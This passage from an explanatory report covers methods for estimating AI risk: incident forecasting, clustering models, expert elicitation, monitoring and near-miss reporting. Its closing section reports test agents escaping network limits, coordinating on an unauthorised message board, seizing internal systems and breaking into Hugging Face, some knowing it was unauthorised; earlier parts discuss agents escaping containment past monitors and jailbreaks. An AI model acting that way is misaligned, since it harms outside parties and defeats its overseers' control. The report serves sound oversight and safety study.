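Forecasts of incident numbers have the same problem. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) used monthly counts from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which rose from about 20 in 2018 to over 500 in late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The paper projected the counts to 2030 with exponential smoothing, which extends a series by giving recent months more weight than older ones. Its three scenarios were more than 2,500 incidents a month with unchecked adoption, about 1,000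 with moderate growth, and fewer than today with strong regulation.

The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and they extend nearly seven years of data by another six. The series combines incidents with hazards that have not yet done harm, and it isn't adjusted for how much AI is used, so it can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. It is better suited to the researchers' question of whether supervisors will have more reports than they can handle, because supervisors have to read reports whether they result from greater danger, wider use or more attentive journalists.

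### Events that trigger other events

The flood formula treats each year as independent of the last. Earthquakes are different, because a large one sets off aftershocks, which can set off more. The rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock, so the tenth day brings about a tenth as many as the first. Seismologists model this with a process in which every event temporarily raises the chance of others. A general version, the Hawkes process, gives the expected rate of events at time *t* as:

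λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ m·e^(−δ(t − Tᵢ))

Here λ₀ is the background rate. Each earlier event, at time Tᵢ, adds *m* to the rate, and this addition fades at speed δ. An event directly triggers m/δ others on average. If m/δ is 0.5, a background event triggers an average of 0.5 events, which trigger another 0.25, and so on, so the cluster averages 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 events, including the first. If m/δ is 1 or more, a cluster can grow without end.

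Clustering can change the risk even when the average number of failures stays the same. In the earlier example, three serious failures were expected in 30 days, with a 95% chance of at least one. If failures always came in groups of three, the chance of at least one would drop to 63%, but any 30-day period with a failure would have at least three. A company with only enough staff to handle one failure at a time would be worse off.

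Cyber attacks cluster, which worries insurers because many customers could claim at once. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) fitted a model in which each attack can trigger others to 2,528 publicly reported attacks from 2021. At first, each attack appeared to trigger 0.61 others on average. But attacks can also cluster because someone has published a flaw in widely used software. The estimate fell to 0.36 when the model included the publication dates of known flaws from the US government's vulnerability database.

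Their estimates imply the following averages per day, with rounding:

| Source of attacks | Without published flaws in the model | With published flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Published flaws | not included | 2.0 |
| Earlier attacks | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Both models give almost the same total but imply different responses. If attacks trigger one another, isolating the first victims quickly helps. If the same flaw causes each attack separately, companies need to repair it even if they have never had contact with a victim. The shared settings file in the previous section posed the same problem, since two failures with a common cause can look as if one led to the other.

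Even the lower figure for contagion is uncertain. In the fitted model, an attack's effect halves in less than half a day, but the database lists attacks only by date. The model may therefore count some attacks as contagion only because other attacks are listed on the same or neighbouring dates.

In *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, Gurjar and Camp (2026) applied the Hawkes process to much more detailed data, 251 million alerts collected by a US university's intrusion detection system between December 2024 and early February 2025. On a random 1% of the data, the Hawkes process fitted better than models without triggering. On the full data, most of the triggering effect disappeared, and the alerts looked more like the result of a background rate that rose and fell smoothly. The triggering effect was strongest when the researchers counted alerts in intervals of one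 or two minutes, and it weakened quickly with longer intervals. Models fitted to one severity class also did not transfer to another.

For forecasting, Gurjar and Camp replaced the Hawkes process with a machine-learning model trained on the recent level and movement of the alert rate. The model predicted whether alerts would reach the level of the busiest 5% of minutes within the next half hour. On data from the final two and a half weeks, it identified 69% to 98.5% of such periods, depending on the severity class. Some of these were probably surges already under way, since the current alert rate was the most useful input. Because many alerts are false, the forecasts reflect the workload of security staff more than the number of break-ins.

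An assessor trying an aftershock model on AI incidents would need to learn from both studies. One incident can cause the next, as when people copy a published trick for getting around a model's safeguards, but incidents can also merely share a cause, as when a faulty update breaks fifty products built on the same model. The assessor should therefore include the release and update dates of AI models in the aftershock model from the start, and check that any triggering effect also appears in data from other systems and over longer intervals.

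### When conditions don't stay the same

A return period is only as reliable as its assumption of stationarity. Water engineers learn this assumption in training and use it throughout their work, as Milly, Betancourt and colleagues explain in *Stationarity is dead* (2008).

Milly and colleagues argue that climate change has made the assumption untenable. The world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure that would last for decades, and planners were sizing it for a climate that would no longer exist. In their view, the profession knew about climate change but had been slow to change its methods.

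If the typical annual maximum in the river town rises by 1 centimetre a year, the chance that the river passes today's 100-year level at least once in the next 30 years is 34% instead of 26%. After 50 years, the chance of passing that level in any one year is about 1 in 37 instead of 1 in 100. A levee built to the old figure would then protect the town much less than it expected.

Milly and colleagues wanted planners to update their analytical methods for changing conditions. The summary in Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management* adds that models should combine observations but can never replace them. One way to update the methods is to let μ in the flood curve rise with time or temperature. The hydrologist then has another number to estimate, and in a short record a few wet years can look like a trend. A longer record gives a steadier estimate but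 includes more years from the old climate. Traces of ancient floods, which are so useful for a stable river, need particular care if the river has changed.

AI systems change faster than rivers do, and several parts change at once. A failure rate measured on one model may not apply to its replacement. The users also change, and new ones may ask a familiar question in unfamiliar words. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, such rewording was enough to turn a very rare harmful answer into a common one. Some users also search deliberately for failures, a source of risk that has no equivalent in rivers.

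New tools can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose the system that fails in 1 of 10 million queries gains access to email. If only 1% of queries use email, but 1 in 100,000 of those fail, the overall failure rate doubles. No amount of data from before the change would have revealed this increase.

A change can also reduce the risk. Cebrian and colleagues tracked the spread of "jailbreak" prompts, which users write to get around a model's safeguards, in a collection of more than 1,400 from December 2022 to December 2023. The number of prompts rose until OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023 and then fell, so a forecast made in May by extending the trend would have been wrong within weeks.

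Hydrologists can use climate models to estimate which way the river will change, but an assessor of AI has no comparable model of what the next version will do or who will use it. Jones and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by drawing the test queries and the later queries from the same source. They suggest that developers use past queries or a small trial release to keep the test queries similar to later ones, but admit that neither method accounts for users who adapt.

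The paper also proposes repeating the forecast during use. A developer would keep measuring the highest elicitation probabilities among recent queries, refit the line and estimate how much longer the system can run at low risk. This helps with gradual change, because the newest data replace the oldest, but it gives no warning of a sudden change, such as the system getting access to email.

A developer can measure the effect of a new model by running last month's queries through it, and the effect of changes among users by running this month's queries through the old model. Keeping separate records for each version, set of tools and group of users also prevents low risk in one group from masking high risk in another.

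Starting a new record for each version of a model makes each record short. A version that handles a million queries a day for two months gets 60 million queries. A failure that occurs once in 10 million queries would happen about six times, enough for a rough estimate of its frequency. A failure that occurs once in a billion queries would have a 94% chance of not happening before the developer replaced the model and started the count again.

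## Estimating probabilities when there is no record

When there are no past failures to count, an assessor can estimate a probability by asking experts. The experts will probably disagree, and they may all be wrong in the same direction. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining their judgements.

### Three experts and one number

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that criminals will use a certain AI system to shut down a hospital within a year. They say 1%, 5% and 20% (invented figures). The assessor could combine these in several ways:

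| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1 + 5 + 20) / 3 | 8.7% |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 1 × 5 × 20 | 4.6% |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 | 4.1% |

The choice of combining rule alone changes the estimate by a factor of two. A regulator with a 5% limit would reject the system under the first rule and accept it under the other two. If the assessor reversed the order of the experts' weights, the result would be 13.6%.

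The plain average makes sense if one of the experts is right and the assessor has no idea which. The plain average depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the geometric mean is more sensitive to very low ones. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the plain average would have fallen only to 8.3%, but the geometric mean would have fallen to 1%. Unequal weights make sense only if the assessor has evidence that some experts judge better than others.

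### Scoring the experts

Roger Cooke's "classical model", set out in 1991, gets that evidence from test questions whose answers the assessor knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

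If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values will fall below the low figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the high figure. The calibration score measures how well the results fit this pattern. As *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains, it is a p-value, which here means the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With *N* questions, the assessor calculates

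2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true values in each range and pᵢ is the expected share, and looks up the result in a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). Three invented experts who each answer 20 questions might score as follows:

| | Below low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high figure | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
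| Ben | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Carla is overconfident, because half of the true values fall outside ranges that should contain 90% of them.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which rises as the ranges get narrower. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight. Informativeness varies much less than calibration does, and a twofold difference is already noticeable. Even if Carla's answers were twice as informative as Ben's, his weight would be more than 2,000 times hers.

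A few people can therefore decide the result. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated the chance that various patients would die within 30 days. Two surgical residents received 93% of the weight based on their performance on 14 test questions. The estimates for the different patients ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights, and from 11.9% to 50.8% with the performance weights.

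Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the test questions identify good judges. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the statistician Robert Clemen suggested that the model probably needs more than ten questions. Even a long list can mislead if the answers depend on one another. If an expert answers 20 questions about next year's food prices, for example, a war could push up all the prices. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that a single event like this can give a perfectly calibrated expert a very low score.

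Critics have also questioned the evidence that performance weights beat equal ones. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and a colleague compared the two on the questions used to set the weights, and with the model's own scoring formula. A later study of 62 elicitations avoided the first problem by using some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise”*, by researchers who use the model, presents the results as strong support for it. But each test used questions from the same elicitation that had set the weights, so the study can't show that skill carries over to a different kind of question.

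### Sixteen years on Montserrat

In 1976, scientists disagreed publicly about a restless volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. The authorities became frustrated, and journalists reported the conflicting views. Volcanologists on nearby Montserrat wanted to avoid a repeat when the Soufrière Hills volcano became active in July 1995, after about 400 quiet years. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) describes how they used Cooke's model there for sixteen years.

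Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) drew on judgments elicited from five scientists in the UK and ten at the observatory. *Risk Assessment Case History: The Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* explains that the experts typically estimated the probabilities of hazardous events over the next 12 months. Analysts combined these estimates with event trees, models of the volcano and census data to simulate the risk to individuals and to the whole population. The results helped officials set the boundaries of the danger zones.

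The procedure's long use suggests that officials found it workable in a crisis, but does not show that it was accurate. The volcanologists also had advantages that an assessor of AI lacks. They were monitoring one volcano with instruments, could compare it with similar volcanoes elsewhere, and could check a 12-month forecast a year later.

### Keeping every defensible view

Seismologists who assess sites for nuclear power stations often use a procedure named after the US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published it in 1997. The procedure is meant to represent the full range of views that a competent specialist could defend with the available evidence, without scoring the experts or pushing them towards a consensus.

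At a series of workshops, scientists argue for their own models of the faults and the shaking. Other experts serve as evaluators and must question every model, including any they helped to develop. They then build a logic tree whose branches are defensible models, each weighted by the evidence for it. A separate panel checks whether the evaluators have left out a reasonable view or failed to justify a weight.

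Suppose one model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of damaging shaking each year and has a weight of 0.7, and another gives 1 in 1,000 and has a weight of 0.3. The weighted average is about 1 in 2,700. The report also shows both estimates, so an engineer can see that the answer depends mainly on which model is right.

In the hospital example, the SSHAC evaluators would keep the 20% estimate if its reasoning was defensible, whereas Cooke's model might give it almost no weight. The SSHAC procedure is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't need test questions, but nobody tests the evaluators' weights against known answers.

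### How SaferAI questioned its experts

SaferAI, whose models of cyber attacks combine many such probabilities, began by estimating the probability of one step in an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how likely it was that a criminal group already inside a large company's systems would succeed in creating and installing working malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%.

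The researchers chose five puzzles from the Cybench hacking test. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest the criminals' AI model could reliably solve. The estimates produced a rough curve relating test performance to the probability of a successful attack.

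The researchers invited 20 experts, seven of whom answered every question. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, including a discussion. On average, they put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Individual answers varied widely, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question.

For the larger ransomware study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, which meant 50 sets of answers in each of two rounds. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The researchers defined the hardest task a model could solve as one it solved more than nine times in ten, and encouraged the experts to consider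 what else such a model could probably do.

Between the rounds, the experts discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. This is a version of the Delphi method, which *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises for forcing experts to agree. In SaferAI's version, the discussion is for clarifying wording and sharing evidence, and experts may still disagree afterwards. The simulation then drew equally on all nine experts, without using test questions to weight them.

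Some answers were still odd. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave the same figure for all five levels of AI.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This check measures consistency, so, as the researchers say, all nine experts could still be far from the truth.

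The link between the tests and attacks is also weak. The researchers found no suitable test of social engineering, in which attackers trick people into helping them, so they used hacking scores even for attack steps that require social engineering.

### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI created its simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps only because all five came from the same model. They sometimes predicted that an AI would help less if it could solve harder tasks, even though the instructions specified that it could also solve all the easier ones.

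In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put the pilot's malware questions to two other models. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's ransomware study. The pilot's experts had worked in two groups, whose estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was 5 points from the group with the higher estimates, and therefore at least 11.6 points from the lower group. Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from the higher group. Whether a language model agrees with experts therefore depends on which experts the researchers asked.

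The models' written reasoning made one mistake easy to find. In the ransomware questions, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the average across all victims, when the question was about only those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI. A panel of people might have made the same mistake, but reconvening them to correct it would have taken weeks.

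Jackson and colleagues point out a circularity: the estimates come from the same kind of system the assessor is judging. A more capable model might also detect the purpose of the questions and give biased answers. Using models from several companies helps to reveal differences, but the models may share blind spots.

### Borrowing figures from a better-documented field

An assessor can also borrow data. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting from a "lookalike", a well-documented process that resembles the use of AI. His example is a warehouse where AI-controlled robots replace conventional ones. The assessor takes the known distribution of the older robots' performance and adds a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure:

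F(AI) = (1 − ε) × F(older robots) + ε × F(extreme failures)

Alternatively, the assessor can start with the old distribution unchanged, refit it as data on the AI robots arrive, and use a statistical test to check whether its shape still fits.

The extreme failures can dominate the result. Suppose an ordinary breakdown lasts one hour and an extreme one lasts 200 (invented figures). The average is 1.2 hours if ε is 0.1% and 3 hours if ε is 1%. Perrier suggests that experts choose ε, so the method still depends on their judgement for the failures that matter most. New data may take a long time to correct a poor estimate. If 1 breakdown in 1,000 is extreme, there is a 74% chance that none of the first 300 will be, and the borrowed distribution may appear to fit well.

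To justify a lookalike, an assessor should show that losses have similar causes in both fields and are counted the same way in both sets of records. The assessor also needs to consider whether failures are equally likely to happen together. Older robots may wear out one at a time, while a faulty update could stop every AI robot in the warehouse at once. Perrier demonstrated how the calculation works on a simulated delivery business, but a simulation can't establish whether any particular lookalike is a good choice.

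### Which test questions suit AI?

According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal question for testing experts is one whose answer is not yet known but soon will be, and which is similar to the real question they will be asked. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices before they estimated future ones.

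An assessor of AI-assisted cyber attacks could ask forecasters to predict the next model's score on a hacking test, the number of victims that ransomware criminals will name next quarter, or the result of a planned trial in which volunteers attempt an attack with and without AI. The trial bears most directly on the risk but is the most expensive. The first two predictions depend on knowledge of AI and of criminals respectively, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts who know both fields are rare. Participants in their workshop left open whether superforecasters could make up for this shortage.

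Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that a language model's accuracy on easy estimates may reveal little about its accuracy on harder ones. They hid the scores of individual AI agents on three hacking tests and asked language models to estimate them from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 did about equally well, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Yet the two models' estimates on the malware questions differed by at least 7.8 points on average, and their similar accuracy on the hacking tests gave no reason to prefer either model.

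Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks.

One surprise would prove little, because events with an 8.6% chance do happen. But several errors in the same direction suggest that the experts expected slower progress in general. Such a shared anomaly also distorts Cooke's scores, because ten questions about AI benchmarks may provide little more information than a single question about the speed of progress.

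SaferAI partly avoids this problem by asking experts what criminals could do with a model that solves a certain puzzle. The experts don't need to predict when such a model will exist, and assessors can measure the capability as it arrives. But the experts may still misjudge how much it would help a criminal.

### Reporting disagreement

A single combined figure does not show whether the experts agreed. The assessor should publish each expert's estimate and reasons, anonymously if necessary, and state which rule produced the combined figure and whether a different rule would change the decision. The report should include the estimates from both before and after the discussion. When Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts saw a summary of one another's views, the average difference between profiles on the same model shrank from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points, although they received no new evidence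 about the risk.

The assessor also needs to find out why the experts disagree. Suppose the expert who gave the hospital attack a 1% chance assumed that the AI system's safeguards would hold, while the one who said 20% assumed that criminals would remove them. If the third expert, who said 5%, accepts both figures, that expert's estimate implies about a 21% chance that criminals will remove the safeguards. The experts then disagree only about how likely criminals are to remove the safeguards, and the regulator can pay specialists to try to remove them before deciding whether the risk is above the 5% limit.

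## Monitoring AI through tests, incidents and near misses

If the specialists fail to remove the safeguards, the result applies only to that model on that date. The next version may be easier to break, and criminals may find a new way around the safeguards. An assessor therefore has to keep measuring after the first estimate, as the river town does with its gauge.

A river gauge is useful because hydrologists know what it measures and the lowest and highest levels it can register. It also takes readings all the time, even when nobody expects a flood, and every town downstream can see them. Assessors of AI have plenty of data, but rarely from a source with these features. They often don't know which events their records leave out.

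### Knowing what the record leaves out

Seismic networks miss many small earthquakes, because the shaking fades before it reaches enough stations or gets lost in the vibration from traffic and wind. The magnitude above which a network catches practically every earthquake is the "magnitude of completeness". Seismologists can find it by looking for the point where the catalogue starts to fall short of the roughly tenfold steps of the Gutenberg–Richter law, as in this invented example:

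| Magnitude at least | Expected from the law | In the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

This catalogue is complete down to about magnitude 3. New stations could double the bottom figure to 8,000 without the region becoming more dangerous. A seismologist looking for a real change would count only earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more.

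AI incidents have no scale of magnitude, but an assessor can still ask which kinds of event would almost always be recorded. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems. California's mandatory collision reports for self-driving cars are perhaps the closest equivalent in AI. Assessors usually have no estimate of what share of other events is reported, such as bad advice from chatbots or blocked attempts by agents to leave their test environments.

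A company can measure the detection limit of its incident log by staging incidents in a test copy of its system. Suppose its engineers simulate 100 deletions of live data and 100 attempts to read a forbidden file. If the log records 98 of the deletions but only 30 of the attempts, the company can trust its count of deletions but should not rely much on its count of attempts.

### Counting accidents that nearly happened

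Reactor cores are rarely damaged, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also studies events that could have led to damage. It set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme for this purpose in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) explains that plants must report every departure from their licensed conditions and every failure of a safety function. Inspectors work permanently at each plant and the penalties are severe, so plants almost always comply.

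For each event that passes an initial screening, an analyst takes the plant's event tree and marks what went wrong. The other safeguards keep their usual probabilities of failure. The analyst then uses the tree to calculate the "conditional core damage probability", the chance that this event would have ended in core damage. If a part was out of order but no emergency occurred, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

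In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside electricity supply. It shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and pumps started. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) estimates the chance that this would have led to core damage at 4 in a million, enough to count as a precursor. (The threshold is one in a million, or higher for some events at some plants.) At Watts Bar, while half of a cooling system was down for maintenance, an operator disabled the other half by closing the wrong valve. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the event fell below the threshold.

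The programme reviewed 165 event reports in 2024, analysed 24 of them and classed nine as precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding for which the plant had issued no event report. A second way of finding events is therefore useful even under a strict reporting law.

Hunter counts 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. The number of precursors can therefore be a poor guide to danger. From the precursors of 1969–1979, analysts estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 435 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). From those of 1980–1981, they estimated once in 6,250 reactor-years. Precursors had not become less frequent, but each was less dangerous, so a count alone would not have shown the improvement.

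The same calculation works for the company whose agent runs behind containment and a monitor. Suppose the agent escapes containment ten times in a year and the monitor catches it every time. If the monitor normally misses 1 in 10 escapes, each escape had a 10% chance of becoming an accident. Ten escapes a year therefore imply an average of one accident a year (10 × 0.1), even though none has happened.

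If the events are independent, the probability of a year without an accident is 0.9^10, or 35%, so one such year shouldn't reassure the company much. The probability of three in a row is only 4%. After three such years, the company should suspect that its monitor is better than it thought, or that accidents are going unnoticed.

The ten catches also help check the monitor's miss rate. If the monitor missed half of the attempts that got past the containment, the chance of it catching all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. But this reasoning requires a separate record of containment failures. If the company knows about the ten events only because the monitor caught them, any that it missed are not on the list, and the monitor will have a perfect score however bad it is.

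A separate record of precursors can reveal mistakes in a fault tree. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) points out that analysts may wrongly assume two failures are independent, whereas data on actual events are largely free of that assumption. If the containment and the monitor fail together more often than the tree predicts, they probably share a cause, such as the settings file in the earlier example.

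The method depends on having an adequate event tree. In 1990 the nuclear programme identified 28 precursors, but it also listed 53 potentially significant events that analysts couldn't assess, either because it was impractical or because they lacked the information. Sattison treats an important event that doesn't fit the model as a sign that the model may be inadequate. An AI programme, with cruder event trees, would probably start with many more such events. It would also have to choose an outcome to replace core damage, and different outcomes, such as a leak of customer data and a long power cut, would need different trees.

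### The instruments for AI

Assessors of AI have five main sources of information, each with its own blind spot:

| Source | What it covers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | What a model or system can do on chosen tasks | How often people or agents use the ability in practice |
| Developers' logs | Inputs, outputs and actions on the developer's systems | What happens after an output leaves those systems |
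| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Events that journalists never hear about |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm and near harm, including public submissions | Events that no outsider knows about |
| Other public signals | Posted conversations, network records, public code | Agents on private machines |

Developers' logs are the closest AI equivalent to a river gauge's continuous readings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of checks. Fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower programs examine anything suspicious, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for patterns the filters missed.

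Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The monitors therefore reported at most 62% of known incidents, and their share of all incidents would be lower if some went unnoticed. The study covered production incidents, so its figure may not apply to an agent that conceals what it is doing.

Outsiders can't normally read the logs of AI systems. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether outsiders could detect a loss of control over AI from public information. The researchers interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and the monitoring of weapons programmes, and listed 12 traces that a loss of control might leave. They rated AI conversations that users post online among the most practical. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British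 think tank, has used such conversations to document hundreds of incidents. Another promising trace is work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires.

Some of the traces are harder to use than the summary of the proposal suggests. Bollinger and colleagues give high priority to detecting systems that copy themselves or make unexpected connections, and argue that this needs no help from AI developers. But in their table, they rate its feasibility as low unless regulators grant access to private data. They consider traffic to the companies that run AI models the most reliable place to look, but the people looking for loss of control generally can't see that traffic, although cloud providers can. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's machine leaves even fewer traces.

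The method was published in June 2026 without a confirmed case to test it on. A break-in at the AI company Hugging Face the next month provided a partial test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI had not yet realised that its own agents were responsible, and each company held only part of the evidence. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

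### How nine industries get people to report

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible. People are less willing to describe their mistakes to an agency that can fine them, so an industry that wants both may need a separate system for each.

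| Industry | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Mandatory, with inspectors on site | Almost complete reporting |
| Aviation | Voluntary and confidential, run by NASA | More than 2 million reports since 1975 |
| Rail | A copy of the aviation system | 23 of 800 railroads took part |
| Pharmaceuticals and medical devices | Mandatory for manufacturers, with other forms for other groups | By one estimate, device manufacturers submit 90% of reports |
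| Pesticides | Many channels, including farm workers, doctors and poison centres | Wide coverage of scattered harm |

Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that a pilot who reports a possible infraction through the aviation system can avoid having their licence suspended. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes the names of the pilot and the airline. Its analysts can phone the pilot with questions first, which would be impossible if the report were anonymous from the start. Without the names, nobody can use the published data to fix a problem at a particular airline, so some airlines also run their own systems with the pilots' union and the regulator.

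Good reports must reach officials who can act on them. NASA's analysts noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. This information did not reach the right officials, who acted only after several accidents. Tamuz also warns that a rise or fall in voluntary reports does not reliably show a change in safety. The same problem affects trends in AI incident data.

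Near misses make up most of what a reporting system could collect. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Reporting systems for near misses are usually voluntary, and researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. Wei and Heim also found that some people fear reprisals even when reports are anonymous.

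Mandatory reporting systems need precise rules. Some US states did not require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, because developers compete fiercely, keep technical details secret and have almost no unions to act as partners. Their evidence suggests using different designs for different harms. Mandatory reports and on-site inspectors, as in nuclear power, would suit the risks from unreleased models, because a few frontier developers hold most of the information about what those models do. Harm to the public is scattered among millions of users, as with pesticides, so it needs many reporting channels.

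Current law covers only some near misses. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Three of the four categories of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so whether a similar event would have to be reported in California probably depends on how officials read the fourth category.

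### Precursors of the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in began with a test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to reveal their full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. They got out, cooperated through a message board that nobody had authorised, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report describe warning signs from May onwards:

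| Date in 2026 | Event | What held | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet during training | The network restriction | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | An internal team notices around this time | The network restriction; the news does not reach the leaders who later handle the incident |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Staff trace it to the test and find the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
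| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service | Staff take the service offline and cancel the agents' access | Testing resumes on 7 July, and agents get out again the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products | The separation of the agents, the network restriction and some of Hugging Face's defences |
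| 19 July | A security alert starts a new investigation | Staff begin stopping the tests | Agents have already gained control of an internal research cluster |

In the alert of 27 June, the tool worked and the staff understood much of what was happening, but the test continued. A fault tree that covered only the technical safeguards would have left out the decision to continue. The agents' own restraint also failed as a barrier. Some agents reasoned that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and went on anyway.

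An analyst treating that alert as a precursor would have needed three probabilities: that the agents would find another way out after a repair, that they would then attack an outside company, and that the company's defences would fail. The published accounts don't include these probabilities. The analyst would also have needed to know how often agents at OpenAI and elsewhere had reached the internet without attacking anyone.

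OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its released products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, the same sequence would be less likely in a released product, but the company would need to know how often those safeguards miss such behaviour to calculate how much less likely.

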